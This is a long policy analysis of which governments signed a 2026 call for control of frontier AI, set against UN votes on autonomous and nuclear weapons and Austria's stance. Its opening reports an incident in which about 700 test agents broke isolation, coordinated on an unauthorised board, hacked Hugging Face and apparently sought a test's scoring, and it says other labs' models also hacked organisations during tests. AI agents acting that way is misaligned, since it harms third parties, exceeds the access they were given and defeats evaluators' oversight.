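In the best-known case, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had probably been responsible, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from each other and from the outside world.

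METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests.

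On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left his research job at Anthropic, said publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the same company, put the chance of that above 10 per cent. Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had acted because representatives of AI companies had expressed concerns, according to Anews.

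Governments had reasons to support the call that had little to do with autonomous weapons. Even those that had never taken an interest in disarmament could read about the Hugging Face attack, and countries that depend on foreign software had reason to worry. Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, joined the October follow-up meeting while her country was dealing with a large cyberattack that AI had probably made easier, according to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*. Moldova is both a sponsor and a signatory, but it hardly needed the weapons campaign to persuade it to sign.

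The UN's Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief on the same day as the call. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both. Five days earlier, he had listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats. Deutschlandfunk's *Zahlreiche Staats- und Regierungschefs fordern verbindliche Sicherheitsregeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that a UN expert body, evidently this panel, wanted stricter rules like those for aviation and nuclear power plants. Regulators must approve aircraft and reactors before anyone may operate them. The leaders ask for tests before release but don't mention requiring permission, so the experts seem to have gone further. The brief probably came too late to influence the leaders, unless they saw a draft.

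### The list, and why the counts differ

The Finnish page names 22 signatories. Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission, and the other 21 represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives the number of countries as 20. Sponsors of the 2025 weapons draft are in bold.

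| Group | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU members | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, **Ireland**, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain |
| Rest of Europe, and Türkiye | Iceland, **Moldova**, Norway, Türkiye |
| Gulf and the rest of Asia | Bahrain, **Kazakhstan**, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Elsewhere | Australia, Canada |

Press reports gave other totals, mostly because they counted different things. Deutschlandfunk's figure of 18 is correct for heads of state and government, because foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries in the version the Dutch government published a day later.

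The extra country may be Austria. The Austrian Chancellery said that Austria had joined, according to Krone's *KI-Regulierung*, although the Finnish page does not mention it. Or the count of 21 may include Finland twice, once for each of its two leaders. Austria supports the call either way. Its state secretary Alexander Pröll spoke at the follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to OTS's *Nobelpreisträger Geoffrey Hinton begrüßt Österreichs Vorstoß für KI-Zentrum in Wien* (2026), an Austrian government press release.

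France did not sign at the launch. Krone and Stanciuc both listed it among the absent powers, along with the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India.

More governments joined later. By 22 October the call had the support of 30 countries and the European Commission, Turkish foreign ministry sources said in Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026). They did not name the newcomers. If Austria was one of the ten newcomers, the other nine remain unidentified and could include any of the missing champions. Leaders from 31 countries attended the October meeting, according to Cotidianul, and agreed that experts would continue the work. Romania's attendance does not make it a signatory.

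### Did sponsors sign more often?

The launch list is the only complete one, so the main comparison uses it and leaves Austria out at first.

| | Signed | Did not sign | Total | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors of the 2025 weapons draft | 3 | 18 | 21 | 14% |
| Other UN members | 17 | 155 | 172 | 10% |
| All UN members | 20 | 173 | 193 | 10% |

The gap between 14 and 10 per cent could be due to chance. If 20 of the 193 members were picked at random, they would include 2.2 sponsors on average, and about 37 per cent of such draws would include three or more (Fisher's exact test). If Austria counts as a 21st signatory, the sponsors' rate rises to 19 per cent, and chance would produce at least four sponsors in about 18 per cent of draws. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent before they treat a difference as meaningful.

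This is a weak test, though, because the list is so short. The result would have been significant at the 5 per cent level only if five of the first 20 signatories had been sponsors. Even if sponsors were twice as likely to sign as other states, the test would detect this only about one time in three. So the result rules out a very strong link between the two campaigns, but not a moderate one.

EU membership predicts signing much better than sponsorship does. Eight of the 27 EU members signed at the launch, or 30 per cent, compared with 12 of the 166 countries outside the EU, or 7 per cent. A random draw of 20 countries would include that many EU members about once in 500 tries. When EU and non-EU countries are considered separately, sponsorship adds little to the prediction. The same is true of being one of the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations to the November 2026 Review Conference.

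| Comparison at the launch | Champions that signed | Other states that signed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 sponsors, EU members | 1 of 4 (25%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| 2025 sponsors, outside the EU | 2 of 17 (12%) | 10 of 149 (7%) |
| 2026 proposers, all | 1 of 7 (14%) | 19 of 186 (10%) |
| 2026 proposers, EU members | 1 of 3 (33%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| 2026 proposers, outside the EU | 0 of 4 (0%) | 12 of 162 (7%) |

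These groups are so small that a single signature changes the rates considerably. Counting Austria as a signatory raises the rate for EU sponsors from 25 to 50 per cent, and for all seven proposers from 14 to 29 per cent. If signatories were drawn at random, at least two of the seven would be among them about 17 per cent of the time. None of the four proposers outside the EU signed at the launch, but that would happen about three times in four if proposing had no connection with signing.

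A common cause seems to explain support for the weapons draft and the AI call better than one leading to the other, since EU states signed the call at similar rates whether or not they sponsored the draft. But EU membership cannot be the whole explanation, because nineteen members were missing from the first list, including the sponsors Belgium and Malta.

### How the organisers' contacts shaped the list

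Six of the 20 signatories are Nordic or Baltic. Of the region's eight states, only Sweden and Lithuania did not sign. Finland and Norway started the call, and four of the other six joined them, a far higher rate than in the EU as a whole. These governments meet constantly, and Norway's prime minister can get a quick answer from Denmark or Iceland. None of the eight sponsored the weapons draft, so if Finland and Norway asked their neighbours first, that would have lowered the sponsors' share of signatories.

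Leaving out the whole region strengthens the case for carry-over. Three of 21 sponsors signed (14 per cent), compared with 11 of the other 164 states (7 per cent). Counting Austria raises the sponsors' share to 19 per cent, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 7 per cent of the time. This is the most favourable result for the carry-over explanation, but it deserves some suspicion because anyone who divides a list of 20 names in enough ways will find a division that looks interesting.

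Latin America, by contrast, has six of the 21 sponsors (Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela) and Panama, which joined the 2026 proposal, but none of them signed at the launch. No other country in Latin America or the Caribbean signed then either, which suggests that the organisers had made little progress there or that something about the text put off the whole region. Costa Rica's absence is therefore weak evidence of its own position. Excluding the region's 33 states, 20 per cent of sponsors and 12 per cent of other states signed, a difference that could still easily be due to chance.

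Absence from the list did not mean opposition. France, for example, did not sign in September but hosted talks on frontier AI safety in November. The United Kingdom did not sign either, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement, Stanciuc reported. Some governments may have preferred their own initiatives, others may have needed more than a few days to consult their ministries, and a small foreign ministry might not have received a request.

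Sponsorship is an imperfect measure too. Sponsoring a General Assembly draft takes almost no effort, and some of the 21 states have done little else for the treaty. Norway, which helped to launch the frontier AI call, counts as an "other" state here despite its work on the expert talks in Geneva. Counting it as a champion would give 4 of 22, or 18 per cent, before Austria is counted.

The unnamed signatories matter more than any of these choices. On a list of 30 countries, we would expect about three sponsors by chance, and seven or more less than 3 per cent of the time. Ireland, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Austria make four, so three more sponsors among the nine unidentified newcomers would suggest a real link, but one more would change very little.

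### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Governments had signed statements on frontier AI before. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety and should test their systems. Brazil, Ireland, the Philippines and Switzerland were among the endorsers. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement in Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Ministers agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped terrorists or other non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors that signed were Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and Switzerland.

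| Statement | Countries | Sponsors of the 2025 weapons draft | Number expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 | 4 | 2.9 |
| September call at launch | 20 | 3 | 2.2 |
| September call with Austria | 21 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Paris, November 2026 | 6 | 0 | 0.7 |

Sponsors are slightly more common than chance would predict on each list except the last. The lists are not independent tests, though, because Seoul was the follow-up to Bletchley and had many of the same guests. They also depended on whom the hosts invited. Invitations went largely to countries with an AI industry, a large population or some regional influence, so Tonga and San Marino had little chance to show their views.

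None of the three sponsors that launched the September call had signed in Seoul, whereas nine of the 17 non-sponsors had, including Canada, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye. The four sponsors that did sign in Seoul (Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and Switzerland) were all absent from the September launch. If a lasting commitment to human control led sponsors to support limits on frontier AI, the same ones should keep signing, but so far mostly different ones have signed each time.

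Some states that resisted a weapons treaty still signed the earlier statements. The United States, India and Israel all signed the one in Seoul, which committed them to very little and concerned terrorists with chemical weapons rather than their own armed forces.

France hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Six governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had been on the September list. Ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French firm Mistral, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when something goes badly wrong. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*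 (2026) also commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and cites the September call among the efforts it builds on.

The six governments that signed in Paris went beyond the September call's general appeal by dealing directly with companies, which accepted commitments of their own. None of the six was among the 21 sponsors leading support for the weapons treaty. That proves nothing by itself, because six UN members picked at random would include no sponsors about half the time.

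Access received more attention two weeks later at a larger gathering, a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados. Finland's transport and communications ministry said the summit's main message was that AI should be well governed and centred on people, with its benefits shared more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, had made a similar point at the October meeting. He wanted the international network of AI safety institutes to admit every willing country, and argued that global trust in AI depends on all countries having the means to evaluate it, Sabah reported.

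### Whether any government endorsed red lines

The statements from Bletchley to Paris do not go beyond step 3. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the obvious place to look for bans on particular uses or behaviours. Its supporters now include more than 300 prominent figures, over 90 organisations, and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists no governments. A former president who signs does so in a personal capacity, and there is no sign that any state has formally endorsed the campaign. Its launch release cites the bans on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents, so its approach is closer to the weapons treaty than anything the September leaders proposed. The treaty's champions might find it easier to support than an inspectorate or a testing regime, since they have spent years arguing for prohibitions. But no government has yet signed anything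 of this kind on frontier AI, so signature lists cannot show whether any would.

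## How the treaty's supporters voted on AI resolutions at the United Nations

The champions of the weapons treaty have backed nearly every UN resolution on AI put to a vote, as have most other countries. The exception was a 2025 resolution on AI in the control of nuclear weapons, which sharply divided governments. In committee, 19 of the 22 champions voted for it, two did not vote and Belgium abstained. The General Assembly appears never to have voted on a limit specifically on frontier AI. Its voting records are therefore evidence of how far the champions' concern for human control extends in military matters, but offer little evidence of their views on commercial models.

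### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

Governments vote twice on each disarmament resolution. The First Committee, to which all 193 members belong, votes in October or November. The full Assembly, or plenary, usually votes on the same text in December. The two counts differ partly because some delegations miss one of the votes. Each count below gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

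| Year | Committee | Plenary | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | The Secretary-General should collect governments' views and report on them |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | All states should hold informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | CCW parties should work to complete the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" |
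| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | States should negotiate an instrument |

The 164 votes often quoted for 2023 were cast in committee, as the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* shows. Human Rights Watch (2024) gave the plenary figure for that year, which was lower, and both counts for 2024. Mixing the two counts can be misleading because support fell by eight votes in committee between 2023 and 2025 but rose by twelve in plenary. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* attributed the 2026 figure to the General Assembly, but it is a committee count, seven votes higher than the committee's 2025 total.

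Support stayed high partly because the resolutions required little. In 2023 the American delegate backed the first one but rejected any parallel process that would weaken the CCW. Human Rights Watch reported that opposition from a few states, notably the United States, kept a mandate for treaty negotiations out of the 2024 resolution. The United States voted against the 2025 and 2026 resolutions, which referred to negotiations, though its government had also changed since 2024. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it extremely disappointing that the 2025 resolution did not reflect how many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty.

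Attendance is a better sign of commitment than a yes vote. Only 96 states attended the consultations that the 2024 resolution set up, so at least 70 of the 166 that voted for the resolution did not. The Secretary-General's report included the views of more than 73 countries, about half as many as had voted to request it.

The 2025 resolution gained sponsors after the UN issued the draft. Stop Killer Robots listed nine more UN members (Armenia, Barbados, Cabo Verde, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Trinidad and Tobago, and Vanuatu) and the State of Palestine. Because they joined late, they have a weaker claim to be champions. None of the nine signed the September 2026 call at its launch. Counting them lowers the sponsors' signing rate from 14 to 10 per cent, the same as for other states, or to 13 per cent if Austria counts as a signatory. The sponsors' apparent small lead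 therefore depends on which sponsor list one uses.

### What a near-unanimous vote can show

The Netherlands and South Korea led a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which covers intelligence analysis and planning as well as weapons. When they introduced it in 2025, 63 states had joined as sponsors, according to a United Nations transcript. Its main new request was for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The General Assembly's First Committee approved the resolution by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported. The vote in the full Assembly was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

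No champion state voted against this resolution or abstained in plenary, but only ten countries did either. A random selection of 22 UN members would have about a three in ten chance of including none of those ten. The champions could therefore have this record even if they cared no more about military AI than other states. The same problem affects that day's plenary vote on autonomous weapons, in which 13 states opposed the text or abstained, none of them champions.

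Sponsorship is usually more informative, because a government has to decide to add its name and may have helped write the text. It becomes less informative as the list grows, and 63 sponsors is nearly a third of the UN's members. Votes on single paragraphs can also be informative. A delegation that dislikes one sentence can ask for a separate vote on it, which makes others take a position on that sentence rather than on the whole compromise. The committee held 11 such votes on the first autonomous weapons resolution. In 2024 the plenary voted separately to keep 19 of that year's paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

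Even a vote against a resolution can be hard to interpret, because a government may agree with the resolution's aim but object to the forum, a phrase in the preamble or the country that proposed it. Delegates sometimes explain their votes afterwards, and these explanations can be better evidence of a government's position than the vote count.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The main paragraph of the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that "human control and oversight" of these systems continue until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The resolution also urges nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that AI will not by itself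 initiate a decision to use the weapons. "Demands" is unusually strong language, but the resolution is not binding.

The plenary vote on 1 December 2025 was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, a much closer result than on the other two military texts. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and none of them is a champion of the treaty.

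The committee had voted 115–8–44 on 31 October. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how each champion voted.

| Position in committee | Champion states |
|---|---|
| Sponsored the original draft | Austria, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta, Mexico |
| Added their names later | Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland |
| Voted yes without sponsoring | Cuba, Guatemala, Liechtenstein, Moldova, New Zealand, Panama, Philippines, San Marino, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka, Switzerland |
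| Abstained | Belgium |
| Did not vote | Tonga, Venezuela |

The other eight sponsors were El Salvador, which joined the original draft, and Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras and Indonesia. Eight of the 16 sponsors were champions of the weapons treaty, while a random group of 16 would have included about two. Of the 20 champions that voted, only Belgium opposed the resolution or abstained. In all, 52 countries did so, and a random group of 20 voters would have included about six of them. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

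Membership of NATO explains most of the imbalance. None of the alliance's 32 members voted for the resolution in committee; 29 abstained, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. Belgium is the only champion in NATO, which relies on nuclear weapons for its defence. Among the countries outside NATO that took part, all 19 champions voted in favour, compared with 96 of the other 116 (83 per cent). Chance would produce a gap like that about 4 per cent of the time, so being a champion may have made some difference apart from NATO membership, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

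EU membership predicted signatures on the September call fairly well, but it predicts little about votes on the nuclear resolution. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, the only EU members outside NATO, voted for it. France voted against, and the other 22 members abstained.

Two of the treaty's champions voted differently on individual paragraphs than on the resolution as a whole. Belgium abstained on the resolution but voted to keep its fourth paragraph, which put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, so it was evidently willing to keep discussing it. Switzerland supported the resolution but abstained on a preamble paragraph about the technical limits of AI, which warns that hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact) and other errors could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The committee kept the preamble paragraph by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions,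 and the agenda paragraph by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions.

RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) pointed out that all nine nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained. Reaching Critical Will's disarmament newsletter, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, described this as a sign of "grave danger". But these governments do not necessarily want machines to launch missiles. The resolution notes that China and the United States affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that France and the United Kingdom have a similar long-standing policy. China abstained and the other three voted no. They may have objected to the resolution's coverage of whole command systems rather than only the decision to launch, or to its description of nuclear disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war.

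### Why the nuclear vote is not a vote on frontier AI

The sponsors of the nuclear resolution wanted to control one military use of AI. A country could comply with every paragraph while its companies trained larger models each year, as long as people stayed in charge of its nuclear forces. The resolution does not require developers to test a model, report an accident or stop at any level of capability. Its preamble encourages research on AI that could help verify disarmament.

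The resolution comes closest to step 4 on the scale of limits (bans on named uses or behaviours). Unlike a frontier AI limit of that kind, it places the duty on nine nuclear-armed governments rather than on the companies that build general-purpose models. Its supporters gave up very little, because none of the 115 countries that voted for it in committee has nuclear weapons. Many of them do, though, use commercial AI or want more of it.

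Comparing the roll call with the September 2026 call shows how separate the two subjects are.

| Committee vote on the nuclear resolution | Countries | Signed the September call at launch | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 115 | 9 | 8% |
| Abstained | 44 | 11 | 25% |
| Against | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Did not vote | 26 | 0 | 0% |

More than half of the leaders who called for AI to stay "under human direction, oversight and control" represented governments that had abstained when Mexico asked for human control over nuclear systems. Finland and Norway, which launched the call, both abstained. All 11 abstainers belong to NATO, so they probably abstained because of the alliance's nuclear policy rather than doubts about human control of AI. The high signing rate among abstainers also reflects the organisers' contacts in northern Europe, and does not mean that supporting nuclear disarmament makes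 a country less interested in frontier AI.

The vote fits part of the carry-over explanation. The nuclear resolution offered champions no computing power, training or money, so a policy of putting development first cannot explain why they supported it. Many of them have evidently applied the principle of human control to more than one kind of weapon. But Austria, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland and Mexico also helped to lead the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, so they had reason to support limits on nuclear command systems regardless of any work on autonomous weapons.

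### The civilian resolutions

The UN General Assembly adopted its main resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, so there is no roll call to show whether the treaty's supporters differed from other countries. Governments negotiated each text until none would object publicly.

The United States led the first of these resolutions, in March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. In it, the Assembly encouraged governments to promote testing and risk assessment before developers release their systems, which is a voluntary form of step 2. It also called on states and others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. That wording resembles step 4, but the Assembly did not name any such systems, and each government can decide that its own systems comply.

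China led the second resolution, in July 2024, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Assembly asked richer countries to share knowledge and resources, and called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase widely read as a criticism of American export controls on chips. The resolution meets several long-standing demands of the G77, but apart from general references to safety, it is about access to AI and hardly limits it.

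Sponsorship of either resolution is almost no guide to a government's priorities, because so many countries sponsored them. More than 120 countries sponsored the American resolution and more than 140 sponsored the Chinese one. At those rates, about 14 of the 22 champions would have sponsored the first by chance and about 16 the second. The United States and China supported each other's resolutions, though they disagree about a good deal in AI policy.

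Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the third resolution, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The resolution calls for an annual report from the panel that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may describe a danger from frontier models but are not supposed to tell governments how to respond.

Consensus broke down over the choice of experts. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate argued that the UN was overreaching. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. None of the treaty's champions voted against or abstained, but 72 member states did not vote at all. Because only four countries opposed the appointments or abstained, the result does not distinguish the champions from other states. Russia and China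 also voted in favour, and supporting a scientific panel did not commit them or the champions to restricting AI models.

| Civilian text | Result | Place on the scale of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | No vote | Mostly step 1, with encouragement for some measures from steps 2 and 4 |
| Capacity-building, July 2024 | No vote | Largely outside the scale |
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | No vote | Step 1 |
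| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | Step 1 |

### Whether the Assembly has voted on frontier AI

None of these resolutions would stop a company from building a more powerful model, or even require it to allow an inspection. The Assembly seems never to have held a recorded vote on mandatory testing of frontier models, a capability threshold or a pause in training. Perhaps the closest it has come to a limit is the human rights clause of March 2024, which passed without a vote.

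The General Assembly has not voted on limits to frontier AI, so the champions' voting records are not evidence that they oppose such limits. None of them has used its experience with disarmament resolutions to force a vote on the subject, though Mexico and Austria have both shown that a middle-sized country can bring a contested resolution to the Assembly and win, even against nuclear powers.

The September call could lead to such a vote, because the international body it proposed would act on capability thresholds. A separate vote on the paragraph setting those thresholds would be especially useful if it contained no promise of computing power or funding, because states such as Brazil or Sierra Leone would then be voting only on the limit. Governments usually try to avoid this by negotiating a package that everyone can accept, so the Assembly may well adopt its first resolution on frontier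 AI without a vote too.

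## Austria and the other high-income supporters

On 29 and 30 April 2024, the Austrian foreign ministry brought delegates from 144 states to Vienna to discuss autonomous weapons. More than 1,000 people took part, and Austria later told the UN Secretary-General that it was the largest gathering on the subject so far. The keynote speaker, Jaan Tallinn, was better known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, and the foreign minister compared the situation to the invention of the atomic bomb. If Austria's campaign on weapons was going to extend to AI in general, early signs would probably have appeared at this conference.

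### What the "Oppenheimer moment" meant

Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, was referring to weapons when he spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment". J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later argued for international control of nuclear technology. Schallenberg went on to ask for rules that would ensure human control and leave decisions about life and death to people, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, added that Schallenberg described a "ring of fire" of wars from Ukraine through the Middle East to the Sahel. He was worried about what machines would do in those wars.

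Austria repeated the comparison a little less confidently in its written submission to the Secretary-General, writing that this "could be" the Oppenheimer moment. The line appears between a sentence about regulating "these weapons" and another about an arms race in them.

Austria used the phrase more broadly in the Chair's Summary, which it released at the end of the conference. It warned there that geopolitical tensions could lead a major scientific breakthrough down a dangerous path, according to Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons*. The breakthrough is presumably AI, since autonomous weapons are only one of its products. But Austria's request was no broader than before. The Summary ends with a commitment to work for a legal instrument on autonomous weapons, as RUSI's commentary noted. States could associate themselves with its key points, but doing so did not mean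 taking a position on general-purpose models.

Oppenheimer himself wanted more than this. In 1946 he was the main scientific author of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international authority control uranium from the mine onwards and run the most dangerous nuclear plants itself. He thought controls that began with finished bombs would come too late. The equivalent for AI would be an authority over advanced chips and large training runs, which Austria did not propose in Vienna.

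In its submission, Austria wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately explain, predict or control, and to require anyone using the permitted ones to understand how they function. If Austria applied the same standard to frontier AI, it would rule out most of the models that developers sell, because they cannot fully explain why a model produces a particular answer. Austria also noted that much of the technology has civilian uses and that private companies design it. It cited this as a reason to include human rights law in the treaty, but asked for rules on data quality, bias and cybersecurity only where the AI is part of a weapon.

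The conference devoted one of its four expert panels to wider relations between people and technology. According to the organisers' outline, *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), the speakers were to discuss what civilian uses of AI could teach about weapons. For support for a weapons treaty to carry over to limits on frontier AI, lessons about weapons would have to be applied to civilian AI. Alexander Kmentt, who was then running disarmament policy at the foreign ministry, moderated the panel with a Costa Rican ambassador, so he had at least considered how civilian AI and weapons relate.

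### Jaan Tallinn's keynote

Tallinn helped to build Skype and then spent much of his money on research into existential risks, threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He co-founded a centre for this research at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, signed the institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, and was an early investor in Anthropic. The foreign ministry's choice of him as a speaker suggests that it wanted to discuss more than weapons.

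His speech, however, was about weapons. He argued that accidental errors could start wars, and that making the weapons more reliable would not solve the problem. DailyAI quoted him as saying that a weapon that could distinguish perfectly between people would make genocide and targeted killing easier. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* also highlighted his emphasis on the targeting of people, which the Chair's Summary treated as a pressing ethical issue. In the speech, he cited civilian AI as evidence of unreliability, including a camera that mistook a referee's bald head for the football.

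The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"* reported that Tallinn called autonomous weapons an existential threat, the phrase he and others use about advanced AI. He also said that countries had stepped out of arms races before and could do so again. Campaigners for a pause make the same case about the race to build more powerful models, so a listener could easily have connected autonomous weapons with advanced AI.

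Two more people from the Future of Life Institute spoke in Vienna, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthony Aguirre shared a panel with Sierra Leone's foreign minister, and Emilia Javorsky joined the one Kmentt moderated. Klare reported that Aguirre argued there for moving the treaty talks from the CCW to the General Assembly. The institute had good access to Austrian officials two years before Austria took a prominent position on frontier AI. But it used that access for the weapons treaty, at least in public, so the access is a doubtful explanation for Austria's later position.

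### Two parts of the Austrian government

Austria's disarmament diplomats still talk about AI, but mostly about its use in war. At the UN consultations in New York in May, Austria (2025) warned that humanity was passing "a defining threshold" and named autonomous weapons as the reason. That October, Austria opened its statement on conventional weapons by discussing the erosion of the laws that protect civilians. Both statements belong to the tradition of humanitarian disarmament.

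In a speech to Asian and Pacific governments in April 2026, Kmentt said that no single forum could deal with the whole subject, particularly if it included military AI in general, and that Austria was also raising it in the Human Rights Council. He mentioned that many components of autonomous weapons have civilian uses but did not suggest limiting them. He also said that a few countries develop the technology while all face the consequences. This argument would also fit frontier AI, but he applied it only to weapons.

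His silence on frontier models is weak evidence, since he was addressing a meeting on non-proliferation and disarmament three months before the attack on Hugging Face. Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger's speech to the General Assembly on 24 September 2026 is a better test, because she could choose her own subjects and the call on frontier AI was three days old. She asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, brought up the *Terminator* films and said that technology must remain under human control. The Tiroler Tageszeitung report on the speech, *Meinl-Reisinger fordert in UNO-Rede regelbasierte Ordnung*, contains no request about frontier models.

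Meinl-Reisinger did use a comparison that fits frontier AI better than it fits weapons. She said the world had not banned atomic energy but had made rules for its peaceful use, and she cited the IAEA as proof that rivals can agree. The IAEA inspects a civilian technology that could be turned to military ends. She was asking for prohibitions on certain weapons, which need a different kind of agreement.

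The Federal Chancellery is mainly responsible for civilian AI. Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digital affairs, speaks for Austria on the subject and is charged with writing a new national AI strategy, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Österreich will KI-Zentrum der Vereinten Nationen nach Wien holen*. He and Chancellor Christian Stocker belong to the conservative People's Party, while Meinl-Reisinger belongs to the liberal NEOS. Civilian AI and autonomous weapons are therefore handled by different offices and coalition parties.

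Pröll asked for a binding international framework on AI at the first UN Global Dialogue in Geneva on 7 July 2026. APA-OTS's *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein* (2026) reported him as saying that waiting until every effect was proven might leave too little time to act. Supporters of the weapons treaty also argue from precaution, but Pröll's main example was the protection of children. Austria joined 16 other states in a coalition for children's rights in the age of AI, which he presented as a continuation of Austria's ban on social media for under-14s. He wanted rules on how people use AI, which need not include tests of frontier models.

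The attack on Hugging Face began four days later, so Austria's interest in binding AI rules cannot have started with that incident, although it may have turned the government's attention to frontier models. Austria had joined the leaders' call by 22 September, according to its Chancellery.

stol.it's *UNO* reported that an Austrian diplomat, apparently the UN human rights chief Volker Türk, asked states to agree on common red lines for AI because so few people have power over it. If Austria's government held this position, it would be at step 4 on the scale of limits. But Türk works for the UN, and his nationality is not evidence of the Austrian government's policy.

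### The proposal for a UN centre in Vienna

Austria made its most substantial proposal on 28 October 2026, at the online meeting Finland and Norway organised to follow up their call. Pröll suggested a UN centre for AI in Vienna, where governments, scientists and companies would develop standards together. OTS reported that the centre could provide expertise on evaluating models and on "confidence-building measures". The Chancellery apparently borrowed that term from arms control diplomats, who use it for steps such as notifying a rival before a military exercise.

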